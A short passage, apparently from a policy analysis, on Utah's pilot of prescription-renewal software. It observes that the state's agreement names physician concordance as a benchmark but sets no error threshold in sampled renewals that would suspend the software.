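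The suspension criterion matters more where sampling replaces sign-off. Utah's agreement names physician concordance as a benchmark for its phases but sets no minimum figure. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, and pharmacists can refer a doubtful renewal to a physician, but neither power sets the number of wrong renewals in a sample of 100 that should stop the software.
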